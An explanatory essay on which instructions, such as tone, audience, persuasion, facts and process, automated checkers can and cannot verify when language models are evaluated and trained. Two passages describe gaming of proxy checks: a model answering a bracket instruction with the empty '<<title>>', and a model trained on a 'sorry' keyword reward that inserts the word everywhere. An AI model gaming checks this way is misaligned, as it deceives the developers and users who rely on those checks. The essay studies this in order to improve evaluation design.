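# Instructions that code cannot check: tone, audience, persuasion, content, conditions and process

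## What does a program need in order to check an instruction?

Instruction following is the ability of a language model, a system that generates text in reply to a written prompt, to do what the user asks in the way they ask. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for deciding whether each reply complied. Many of these benchmarks contain only instructions that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword, so they leave out much of what people ask for. Checking by program makes testing inexpensive and repeatable, and developers now use the same kind of program in training to reward a model when its reply passes.

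Take an invented case. A landlord attaches the water company's notice to a prompt and types:

> Write a letter to my tenants about the two-day water shut-off. Keep it under 150 words. It should sound calm and apologetic, and be clear to people who read little English. It should persuade them to store water the evening before. Use the dates and streets in the attached notice. If the tenant has reported a medical need, include the emergency number. Consider three openings before you choose one.

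A program that has only the finished letter can check just one of the landlord's conditions, the word limit, even though the request is routine and an office assistant would finish it in a morning.

### Requests, constraints and checkers

The letter is the *request*, meaning the task itself. Each condition that the letter or the work behind it must meet is a *constraint*, and this prompt has seven. A *checker* is a short program that decides one constraint. Written as a function, it takes the constraint c and the response y:

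v(c, y) = 1 if y satisfies c, and 0 if it does not.

For the landlord's first condition, c is "fewer than 150 words". The checker splits y at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with 150. The constraint includes its own parameters, such as the number 150 here or the keyword in a keyword constraint.

This function takes very little input. It has no access to the water company's notice, any list of tenants with medical needs, the tenants themselves or a record of how the model produced its text. If a verdict depends on any of these, someone has to supply the missing information or find another way to judge.

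The output is just as simple, either a 1 or a 0, though some benchmarks allow values in between. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses checkers that return a degree of compliance between 0.0 and 1.0. That might be useful for a word limit, since 152 words is a smaller violation than 400, but the checker still receives the same inputs.

### IFEval and the verifiable instruction

The current form of this approach comes from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in November 2023 in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They objected that human grading was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether a response meets a constraint, could only be as good as the judging model. They therefore limited the benchmark to what they called verifiable instructions, for which a "simple, interpretable,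 and deterministic program" can check compliance. A person can read an interpretable program's code to see why a response failed, and a deterministic program gives the same response the same verdict every time.

They found 25 types. Some govern words and letters (include these keywords, avoid those, use this letter N times), and some govern length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others set the language, capitalisation or punctuation, or ask for a format such as a bulleted list, a title in double angle brackets or valid JSON (a standard notation for structured data). The researchers then wrote 541 prompts, each with at least one such instruction. They appended one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and finally edited every prompt by hand.

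Zhou and colleagues left tone off their list of instructions that a program can check. They give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with an unclear standard, because people read the same text differently. One of their sample prompts asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. The program checks whether the repeated text matches the original, but not whether a name like "Timey-Wimey 5:28" is funny.

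The same goes for the request as a whole. Another sample prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words. A five-word answer that gives the wrong name would pass the length check, because the program checks only the constraint and not the quality of the answer.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, wrote a formal grammar for constraints on text. Every basic constraint in it concerns either a count or a position, at the level of characters, words, sentences or paragraphs. "Use the word 'happy' at most three times" becomes count(text, word, "happy") ≤ 3, and "the third word must be 'happy'" becomes pos(text, word, 3) = "happy". Basic constraints can be combined with *and* and *or* to express quite elaborate demands, and a parser returns True or False for each. Yao and colleagues remark that the grammar would extend easily to sentiment once someone implemented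 the semantic check, which they left to future work. That check is difficult because a program can count the word "sorry" by matching letters, but no such rule determines whether a text is apologetic.

### Even a word count needs conventions

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few verifiable instructions are fully verifiable by objective and automatic means. Their example is an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". Suppose a model writes exactly that sentence but puts it in bold, using the asterisks of Markdown, a common notation for formatting plain text. A program that compares strings would reject the email because of the added asterisks. This is a *false fail*, in which the check rejects a response that follows the instruction.

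Their remedy is a second, looser check. It tries every combination of three changes to the response: removing the asterisks, removing the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), and removing the last line ("Hope it helps"). Including the unchanged response, this gives eight versions, and the instruction counts as followed if any of them passes.

The looser check introduces the opposite error, a *false pass*, in which the check accepts a response that breaks the instruction. Both errors can occur with the landlord's letter. If the model writes a 145-word letter and introduces it with "Sure, here is a letter you can send:", the reply runs to 153 words and the strict check fails it, though the letter itself is short enough. If the model writes a 155-word letter with no introduction, the loose check may pass it, because dropping the letter's opening line can bring it under the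 limit.

In 2023, GPT-4 was scored as following every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 43.1% and 47.0%. The gaps are modest, but they include both correct responses that the strict check wrongly failed and incorrect responses that the loose check wrongly passed, and the totals don't show how many there were of each. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

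Another way around the problem is to decide in advance which text counts as the response. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) scores only the text between a pair of answer tags, and strips bold, italics and headings before any checker runs. This solves the cake problem and removes most chatty introductions. But three of the 15 models used the tags in only 47%, 67% and 73% of their responses. When the tags were missing altogether, the program had to score the full response.

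A program that counts words also needs a definition of a word. A program that splits text at spaces counts "two-day" as one word, while one that counts unbroken runs of letters counts two. Chinese has no spaces between words. *Logical AI OS* (2026), a study of instruction following that also audits its own checker, excludes punctuation from length and counts each Chinese character as one, along with each run of Latin letters or digits. With these and several other rules written into the code, the checker's correct verdicts rose from 114 to 173 out of 176. The author's own principles were the standard of correctness, so the rise shows that a checker can apply a convention consistently once somebody has chosen one, but not that the convention is what a user would have meant.

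These ambiguities need not prevent a program from checking an instruction. A landlord who says "under 150 words" will accept any sensible way of counting, and most letters will fall clearly on one side of the limit. A constraint is *code-checkable* if a checker gives the right verdict on it in all but rare edge cases of this kind. The definition allows for ambiguity about bold type and hyphens but excludes constraints whose ordinary cases are in doubt.

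IFEval is still a standard test. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of model evaluations, includes a version that runs on an adapted copy of the original code. IFEval's successors also test only constraints that a program can verify, and they acknowledge the drawbacks as IFEval did. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), for example, says that many constraints from real users have no easily verifiable ground truth and that its own constraints can seem contrived.

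### Many names for the divide

Researchers now have several names for constraints that code cannot check. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls a constraint *hard* if simple rules or code can verify it and *soft* if verifying it requires semantic judgment, as with style. It uses code to check hard constraints and a model judge to check soft ones.

They also tested whether this division of labour works. The task was to pick, from two responses, the one that followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code alone was right 60.6% of the time and a model judge (QwQ-32B, a reasoning model) 31.5%. When it broke only soft ones, code was right 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. None of these figures is high, and the lowest are well below 50%, presumably because a method that cannot separate the two responses is marked wrong. But code did much better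 than the judge on hard constraints and much worse on soft ones, which suggests that the labels track a real difference in what each method can do.

Papers differ on exactly where to draw the line between instructions that code can check and those it can't. Peng and colleagues count only length, format and keywords as hard and treat everything else as soft. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine types of *rule-based* constraints and ten types of *model-based* ones. It treats tone, factuality and persuasiveness as model-based. Format is one of the nine rule-based types, but it is also among the three most frequent model-based types. The training method in *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses *scripts* for format and length, and has a model judge apply *criteria* for style and coherence.

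*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify each constraint as *logic* or *semantic*. The model then writes a Python checker for each logic constraint. If the code still crashes after three repair attempts (the default), the system hands the constraint to a model judge, in effect treating it as semantic. The boundary between the two classes therefore depends partly on how well the model can program.

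Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, instead divides instructions by whether a ground truth exists. An instruction is *objective* if one exists and *subjective* if not, as with instructions about tone. Checking an objective instruction may still require reading comprehension, as when a text must agree with given facts. The landlord's clause about dates and streets is therefore objective for Shergadwala, soft for Peng and colleagues, and model-based in *RECAST*, though all the researchers would presumably agree about what checking it involves.

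The strangest classification is in *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on instructions that another copy of it makes progressively harder. The paper describes soft constraints as ones that rule-based methods cannot verify, but the 25 soft types in its appendix include limits on the number of words, sentences and paragraphs, output in JSON or HTML, and text entirely in lowercase. One of its examples of a soft constraint is a 50-word poem. Word, sentence and paragraph counts, JSON and lowercase also appear in its separate list of hard constraints. The soft list reads like a general catalogue of constraint types that was labelled "soft" as a whole. The label makes little difference in SEIF, because a model judge scores both kinds, and the worked examples in the judge's prompt include a ban on commas. But a reader who took "soft" to mean that code cannot check a constraint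 would be wrong about many of the 25 types.

"Hard" and "soft" also have an older meaning. *U-Define* (2026) explains that in automated planning, a hard constraint is one that a valid solution must meet, and a soft constraint is a preference. In this sense, the emergency number is a hard constraint, whether or not a program can check it.

*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses four categories instead of the two-way split. It tags each of its 642 constraints by where compliance would be visible: in the words of the final reply, in the structure of files, in behaviour such as a passed test, or only in the intended meaning. This approach is more useful for the landlord's prompt, because checking most of his conditions requires information that isn't in the letter's text.

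### The landlord's conditions, one by one

| Condition | Does a checker settle it? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | Yes | Nothing, once someone has fixed how to count words |
| Calm and apologetic | No | An agreed line between letters that are and letters that are not |
| Clear to people who read little English | No | The readers, and what they understood |
| Persuasive enough that they store water | No | What the tenants do the evening before |
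| Dates and streets as in the notice | No | The notice, and a way to tell what the letter says about each date and street |
| Emergency number if the tenant has reported a medical need | No | The tenant's record, which shows whether the *trigger*, the condition that makes the instruction apply, holds |
| Three openings considered first | No | Evidence of the work, which a finished letter does not contain |

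A program can lack different kinds of information, and some are far easier to supply than others. A landlord can provide a copy of a notice, for example, but can't provide a record of next Tuesday evening because it hasn't happened yet.

A programmer asked to check these clauses anyway would probably use a *proxy*, a property that code can check in place of the one the instruction names. For "apologetic", the program might search for the word "sorry". It would find that word in "We are sorry for the trouble", but also in "You will be sorry if you forget to store water", which is a warning.

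## Is the obstacle undecidability, vagueness or missing evidence?

Searching for "sorry" is a poor way to recognise an apology, but questions of tone are not undecidable in the exact sense, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. That sense fits a much smaller group of instructions, those that ask for a program. Some researchers borrow the language of computability theory to give practical advice. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) recommends rule-based checks for "decidable properties" such as formatting, and model judges for more subjective ones, which is reasonable as practical advice.

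### Tone and the finite table

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if it covers infinitely many inputs and no single program answers it correctly for all of them. Whether the landlord's letter is apologetic can't be undecidable in this sense, because the letter must have fewer than 150 words and only finitely many letters are that short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and ignoring punctuation, there are about 10⁷⁰⁰ of them. Suppose some fixed rule sorts these letters into apologetic and not apologetic. Then there is a table that lists each letter with a 1 or a 0, and a program that looks up the letter and prints its number is a correct checker. The same argument works for any other rule that gives each letter one fixed verdict, even a rule about beauty.

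Philosophers of mind have discussed the same table. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible conversations so far. If conversations have a maximum length, the table is finite, so the machine is possible in principle. Aaronson objects to the table's size, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that most of the table would be nonsense. The same is true of the 10⁷⁰⁰ letters.

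So the argument shows that a program exists, but not how to write it. The table is too large to store with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The argument also assumes "some fixed rule" for sorting the letters. If the landlord and his tenants would sort them differently, there are at least two tables. A program could compute either one, but no theorem determines which to use.

### Instructions that ask for a program

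Suppose a user types "Write a program that halts on every input." A program halts if it finishes rather than running forever. Whether it will halt can be very hard to judge, even for a program of a few lines. For example, a short program could search the positive whole numbers for a solution to Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and halt when it finds one. It never halts because there is no solution, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that.

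Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H predicts that the program halts, and halts if H predicts that it runs for ever. When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about that case.

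In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to almost everything a program does. His theorem concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on how a program behaves when it runs, such as "halts on every input" or "returns the square of its input". *Syntactic* properties depend on the program's text, and a short checker can check for one such as "contains an if-statement". Rice proved that every semantic property is undecidable unless it is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

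The proof turns a checker for any such property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a checker C could decide property P for all programs. Take a program that runs for ever on every input, and assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, make the same argument about the property of lacking P.) Since P is not trivial, some other program b has it. Now take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t that does two things when it receives an input j:

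1. It runs a on i and throws away the result.
2. It runs b on j and returns the result.

If a halts on i, t reaches step 2 and behaves exactly like b, so t has P. If a never halts on i, t never gets past step 1 and behaves like the program that runs forever, so t lacks P. C's output on t would therefore show whether a halts on i. Turing proved that no program can do this in general, so C cannot exist.

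A finite table of correct verdicts also exists for programs if the nephew limits their length to 5,000 characters, because there are then finitely many candidates. But no general method can produce the right table for every limit he might choose, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Filling in a single row can also take a great deal of work, as with the Fermat program.

Programmers often work around Rice's theorem by using checkers that make only one kind of error. For example, a checker for halting might accept only programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts and no function calls itself, directly or through other functions. All such programs halt, so the checker never gives a false pass, but it wrongly rejects many programs that break these rules and still halt.

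### A proof along with the program

The nephew could also ask for a proof that his program halts. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list, so a program can check it step by step. The checker now has an extra input:

v(c, y, p) = 1 if p is a valid proof that y satisfies c, and 0 if it is not.

Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker no longer has to discover whether y halts, only confirm an argument that somebody else found. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) points out that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in its proofs, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A proof checker is also a small amount of code, which people can verify separately.

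In this arrangement, a 0 means only that the proof failed, and the program may still be fine. For any sound proof system, there are programs that halt on every input even though the system cannot prove that they do.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem have applied the method to 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many partly random inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that they automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and that Claude then proved the code met them. The proofs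 come to about 180 million lines, written for the proof-checking system Rocq.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover inputs under 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proof shows that the program exits normally on all of these inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs is finite but has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can only sample them.

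Hardly anyone wants a library to crash, so the researchers could state this property without asking what each library was for. That does not work for logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a piece of software should work. Somebody has to write down those rules before anyone can prove that the software has no logic bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specification and the model of the system. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in this step being difficult, but their point is hard to dispute. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but notes that formally verified systems can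 still have bugs.

The landlord has a worse version of the same problem. A library's developers could probably agree on most of its implicit rules if they tried to write them down, but it is much less clear that the landlord and his tenants could write down what makes a letter apologetic.

### No agreed rule

One way to test whether an instruction lacks an agreed rule is to give two competent readers the response and any facts they ask for. If they still disagree about whether the response complies, and neither has misread anything, they are applying different standards or no settled standard covers the case.

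Vagueness is one source of such disagreement. Suppose someone removes words of regret one at a time from a letter that plainly apologises, until only the dates and streets remain. The first version is apologetic and the last is not, but few readers could name the word whose removal made the difference. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the same problem arises when someone takes grains of sand from a heap one by one.

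Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves the finite table with a single correct version, but either way a programmer cannot write one that is known to be correct. Epistemicists, the best known of whom is Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. If they are right, there is one correct table for "apologetic", but no one could ever confirm that they had it. Many other philosophers hold that borderline cases have no definite answer. If so, neither 1 nor 0 is correct for some rows, and anyone who fills them in is making a decision rather than recording a fact.

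People can also disagree about a case that none of them finds borderline. Suppose one tenant thinks a calm letter should be brief and factual, and another thinks it should reassure. They might reach opposite verdicts on the same letter, each quite sure, because they disagree about what "calm" means. A sharper boundary for one tenant's standard would not satisfy the other.

Lawyers have long thought about this problem because they also have to apply general words to particular cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Hart's view that such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture* in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961).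 Law has to address classes of people, acts and things, so it depends on people's widely shared ability to recognise instances of those classes. That ability eventually fails when a case arises that the makers of the rule had not imagined.

Bix (1991) traces the idea to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Waismann, who introduced the term "open texture", described it as something like the possibility of vagueness. A word that has caused no trouble so far may still turn out to be unclear later. The landlord might think he knows what an apologetic letter is until he receives one that reads "The water company regrets the inconvenience". The letter reports somebody else's apology, and he had probably never considered whether that makes a letter apologetic.

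Hart's picture is more encouraging for programmers than it may look, because most cases can fall in the core, where the answer is clear. A letter that warns tenants they "will be sorry" is clearly not an apology. Even the word limit has a penumbra of unclear cases, but ordinary letters fall well outside it. For any instruction, what matters is how often ordinary responses fall in the penumbra.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, challenged the core as well. He asked whether the rule would forbid a group of patriots from mounting a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it seems odd to say that the memorial breaks the rule. In Schauer's account, Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. Even if that goes too far, the example shows that a rule's purpose sometimes overrides its wording.

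Tests of language models can also follow the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. In their work on the training method IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write a blog post title and wrap it in double angle brackets "like <<title>>". A model can reply with only the characters "<<title>>", and a program that looks for paired brackets will wrongly accept this. The error is the opposite of the one in Fuller's example, where a literal reader would wrongly forbid the truck because it is within the words of the rule but outside its purpose.

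### Facts that the response does not contain

Some instructions have a clear rule, but code still cannot check them because the verdict depends on something outside the text. An instruction is of this kind if identical text could follow it on one occasion and break it on another, under the same standard.

The landlord's clause about dates is an example. A letter that announces a shut-off on 12 and 13 March is correct if the water company's notice gives those dates and wrong if it gives others. But v(c, y) has only one value for each instruction and response, so it must be wrong in one of the two situations. This barrier is stricter than Rice's theorem. Turing and Rice ruled out a program that handles every case, but here no table, model judge or human reader working only from the letter could be right in both situations.

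Among the landlord's other clauses of this kind, persuasion depends on the readers, the three openings depend on the process, and the emergency number depends on the tenant's record. The emergency number is also difficult to check because a correct letter to a tenant with no medical need does not show what the model would have written to a tenant who has one.

The remedy is to supply the evidence, which turns the function into v(c, y, e), where e is the notice, the tenant's record or whatever else the verdict depends on. Sometimes a short program can then do the check. If the landlord's software adds a field marked "medical need" to each tenant's record, a program can read the field and search the letter for the number. In other cases the evidence creates a new reading problem. Even with the notice, a program still has to work out what the letter asserts about each date.

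### No short program that can read it

The remaining obstacle appears when the text contains all the evidence needed and readers agree on whether the instruction was followed. Suppose the landlord adds, "Say that the water will be back on Thursday." Almost any English speaker could check this. The letter might contain "Supply resumes on Thursday morning", "Everything will be working again the day after Wednesday" or "Do not expect the water back on Thursday". A search for "water", "back" and "Thursday" accepts only the last, which is the only one that breaks the instruction.

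This obstacle is present when readers who see only the response agree on the verdict, even for examples written to fool a program, but every short program that people have tried misjudges some ordinary responses. Guo and colleagues say the constraints that RECAST leaves to a model judge "resist codification", which covers both this obstacle and the absence of an agreed rule. The distinction matters because better software might help when readers agree and only the software is lacking, but it will not help when readers disagree.

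It should not be surprising that some instructions have no short program to check them, because there are far more possible rules than short programs. There are about 10⁷⁰⁰ different letters that could be written, and each yes-or-no rule assigns a 1 or a 0 to every one of them, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power 10⁷⁰⁰. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are only about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of at most 10,000 characters. Almost all rules therefore lack a program that short, and word limits and keywords are rare exceptions.

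This does not prove that the rule "says the water will be back on Thursday" has no short program. Most possible rules are random assignments that no one would want to state, and the rules people can express in a sentence are a special group. The evidence that no short program can check a text's meaning is that programmers have tried for decades to write one and failed. That is good evidence, but unlike Rice's theorem, which is proved, it could be overturned if someone found such a program.

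### Is a model judge not a program?

A model judge is software, and with its random choices switched off it can return the same verdict every time. It can also fill the same role in a larger system as a rule-based checker, as in RECAST, where both kinds of validator return a 0 or a 1. So if a model judge can recognise an apologetic letter, it seems a program can check tone after all.

This is right in the broad sense of "program", and the finite table had already shown that such a program could exist. But it differs from a word counter in how we can check that it works. A person can read a word counter's code and conclude that it is correct for every possible letter, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers in a language model and conclude that it returns a 1 exactly when a letter is apologetic. The only way to test that is to compare the model's outputs with people's judgments on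 a sample of letters, and hope that other letters resemble the sample. A later section covers how well the two agree.

People also compare checkers with human verdicts, as in the audit in *Logical AI OS*, but they do this to find out whether the code uses a sensible convention. Anyone can read the code to see whether it applies that convention. A model judge has no stated convention to check it against. A formal proof that a tone judge conforms to a convention, like Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries, would need a formal definition of "apologetic". Anyone who had a short definition could write a checker from it and dispense with the judge.

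Randomness is a less important difference, although it causes real trouble. Zhou and Shbita report that scores on ComplexBench, a benchmark that uses a model judge for part of its scoring, varied by up to 2% when the same judge rescored the same outputs with different random seeds. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* that this instability affects training. They took 100 prompts, each with a group of 16 responses, and scored every group ten times. Training of this kind rewards a response for scoring above its group's average and penalises it for scoring below. With model judges alone, the same response switched between reward and penalty in 18.6% of cases, and adding code for the checkable constraints reduced this to 11.8%. Developers could remove much of this variation by fixing the seed or averaging many runs, but a judge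 that consistently mistakes warnings for apologies would still do so.

A model judge mainly helps when an instruction is hard to check because no short program can do it, since the model can read the response. If the check depends on a fact that isn't in the response, someone has to put that fact in the judge's prompt. If there is no agreed rule, the judge will still return a verdict, but it will apply a standard that nobody has chosen or written down.

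### A 60-word introduction, the passive voice and a blank to fill

Weng and colleagues wrote detailed rules for deciding which instructions code can check. In their system, a language model reads each prompt, extracts only the constraints that Python code can check by matching strings, counting or simple heuristics, and writes a checker for each. It extracted 8,887 constraints from about 5,000 prompts. Most of the rules about what to leave out concern constraints that look checkable at first.

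"The introduction should have 60 words" is on the list of exclusions. A program can easily count 60 words, but it also has to know where the introduction ends, which Weng and colleagues class as a matter of meaning. In many letters, readers would agree on where that is, and the obstacle is the lack of a short program to find it. If a letter drifts gradually from greeting to business, readers might disagree, and then there is no agreed rule either. The extracted constraints nevertheless include 635 about what a numbered paragraph must contain or how it must begin or end. A user may mean the same thing by "the introduction" and "the first paragraph", but a program can find the end of the first paragraph because a blank line marks it, while an introduction has no such mark.

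Weng and colleagues also exclude the passive voice from code checking because, they say, it takes deep linguistic judgment, even though grammar books define it. A program that searches for a form of "to be" followed by a word in "-ed" would flag "The tenants were tired", which is not passive, and miss "The company got fined", which is. Readers who know some grammar would mostly agree on both sentences, so the obstacle is again the program. Parsing software does considerably better than a word search, but the best of it is trained on examples, so users establish its accuracy the same way they would a model judge's. A few sentences would be doubtful even to a grammarian. "The valve was closed" may describe an action or the valve's state, and sometimes only knowing what happened can settle which.

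Their third example is an instruction to use the template "els [adjective] de [city]", Catalan for "the [adjective] ones from [city]". A program can confirm that the fixed words are there with something in between, but it can't tell from the letters alone whether that something is an adjective or a city. Checking the second blank partly requires knowing which places are cities, a fact about the world that a list could supply. Without such a list, a response that copies the template with its brackets unfilled would pass, like the empty blog title.

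Some exclusions prevent a program from enforcing requirements that the user never set. For example, "Discuss the relationship between ABCDF and climate policy" yields no constraint. Requiring the topic as a keyword would be too strict, because a response can discuss a subject without using its exact name.

The rules are more lenient about language. "Written in English" counts as checkable, and its sample code rejects any text with Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Cyrillic characters. The code then requires at least 20 Latin letters and at least two occurrences of words from a list of 12, among them "the", "is" and "in". The Dutch sentence "Het water is morgen in de hele straat afgesloten" would pass, because "is" and "in" are also Dutch words. An English letter that gives a tenant's name in Cyrillic would fail, and so would the one-word answer "No."

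Readers hardly ever disagree about whether a letter is in English, so the obstacle is again a missing program, with a proxy used in its place. The proxy is probably good enough for most training data. Weng and colleagues also tell the model to write the weakest faithful checker it can when a constraint is too vague for a reliable one. They choose to risk false passes in order to avoid false fails.

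### Changing the instruction

A user who wants a program to check an instruction can also change the instruction, for example by defining a term in it. The landlord could ask for 60 words in "the first paragraph" instead of "the introduction", or list the cities that can fill the blank in the template. He would lose very little, and both he and the model would have an exact definition of what counts.

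Unlike a proxy, a stipulation appears in the request. When a tester privately searches for "sorry" to check "apologetic", the instruction keeps its ordinary meaning, so the search can give the wrong answer. If the landlord himself writes "include the sentence 'We are sorry for the inconvenience'", a search for that sentence can't be wrong, but he has asked for something else. A cold letter containing that sentence would comply, and a warm apology in other words would not. Anyone who stipulates a definition can ask whether they would be content with the cold letter and unhappy with the warm one.

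Hart saw the same problem in law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he considers rules so precise that officials never need to use judgment. He objects that such rules settle in advance cases that nobody can yet foresee, including some that the rules' makers would have wanted to leave out. This kind of precision suits matters where predictability is more important than getting each case right, which is true of a word limit but usually not of an apology.

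The other way is to demand a certificate, an extra output that a short program can check and that guarantees the property. The clearest example is a proof submitted with a program. The instruction "halts on every input" keeps its exact meaning, but the task is harder because the model must also prove that its program halts, and a correct program without a valid proof fails.

Weaker certificates are possible for ordinary text. The landlord could ask the model to quote, after the letter, the sentence in the notice that each date came from. A program can confirm that those sentences appear word for word in the notice, but not that the letter reports them correctly. If he asks for the three openings, a program can count them, but the model may have written two of them after settling on the third.

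A proof needs an exact statement to prove, so there can be no certificate for "apologetic" until the landlord defines it exactly. The no-crash proofs also needed a specification, but the fuzz tests had already supplied one.

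## Can tone be reduced to rules?

People use "tone" for several kinds of quality, and the landlord can't define "apologetic" exactly until he knows which kind it is. One is emotion, such as calm, sadness or cheerfulness. Another is formality, the difference between "Hi all, water's off Tuesday" and "Residents are advised of an interruption to supply". A third is attitude towards the reader, as when a writer apologises, warns or reassures. A fourth is imitation, as in a request to sound like Shakespeare or like a company's earlier letters. The landlord asked for an emotion, "calm", and an attitude, "apologetic".

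*LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Its method trains models on instructions whose constraints depend on one another, and its list of 21 soft constraints has separate entries for tone and emotion, stylistic form, writing for a particular audience, and the style of a particular author.

The kinds of tone are separate in theory, but changing one can affect another. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, found that making a text more formal softened its emotion in 14% of general texts and 24.5% of social-media posts. A landlord who adds "keep it formal" to his prompt may therefore get a weaker apology.

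### One sentence, two tones

Suppose the landlord writes "We are sorry for any inconvenience." Most tenants would read this as an apology in a letter that explains the shut-off and offers to carry bottled water upstairs. The same sentence is a brush-off if it is his whole reply to a tenant who has written three times about a dry tap. A rule applied only to the sentence would have to classify it the same way in both cases.

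Ren and colleagues had three people judge whether responses satisfied soft constraints, with 1,800 judgments in all and a majority vote where they disagreed. For style, tone, sentiment and level of detail, raters were to "consider the overall response rather than a single word or phrase". A response did not have to be perfect, but it failed if it only partly followed the constraint. These rules still leave a lot to the rater's judgment. For example, they include no formula for weighing a letter's warm opening against a closing threat to tenants who are behind on rent.

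Even the whole response may not be enough to judge its tone. The short reply is a brush-off because the tenant had already sent three messages, which the reply doesn't include. Yu and colleagues give similar examples for formality. The word "age-old" might seem formal in general but not in a professional setting such as scientific peer review, and "Blue is my favorite color" would be too personal for an official statement. So judging tone is difficult partly because evidence is missing, and showing the judge the earlier messages could supply it.

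### The word "sorry", before and after training

A search for "sorry" ignores all of this, but it might still be right often enough to be useful. In an invented example, a model writes 100 letters, and readers find 60 of them apologetic.

| Invented numbers | Contains "sorry" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers find it apologetic | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Readers do not | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

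The search's *precision*, the share of accepted letters that are apologetic, is 48 out of 68, or 71%. Its *recall*, the share of apologetic letters that it accepts, is 48 out of 60, or 80%. It produces 20 false passes and 12 false fails.

The search matches the readers' judgments on only 68 letters (48 correctly accepted and 20 correctly rejected). A program that accepted every letter would match them on 60.

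Now suppose a developer uses the search in training and rewards the model whenever "sorry" appears. The model learns to add the word every time, because that is the easiest way to earn the reward. If the letters are otherwise the same and the added word doesn't change any reader's judgment, the pass rate rises from 68% to 100%, but readers still find 60 of the 100 letters apologetic. Recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 60%, the same as if the search accepted every letter.

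The original 71% depended on writers tending to say "sorry" more often when they apologise than when they don't. Training on the word removes that difference, so an error rate measured beforehand no longer applies. The result could also be worse than in this example. The model gets no reward for explaining the shut-off or offering help, and if it stops doing so, fewer than 60 letters will be apologetic while the pass rate stays at 100%. Adding "regret" and "apologise" to the list would reduce the false fails at first, but it would also give the model more words to pass with.

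### Word lists against readers

Real word lists are more complex than this. VADER and TextBlob, two popular programs for measuring sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), give each listed word a score and combine the scores by rules. VADER's rules account for negation, capitals and exclamation marks, among other things.

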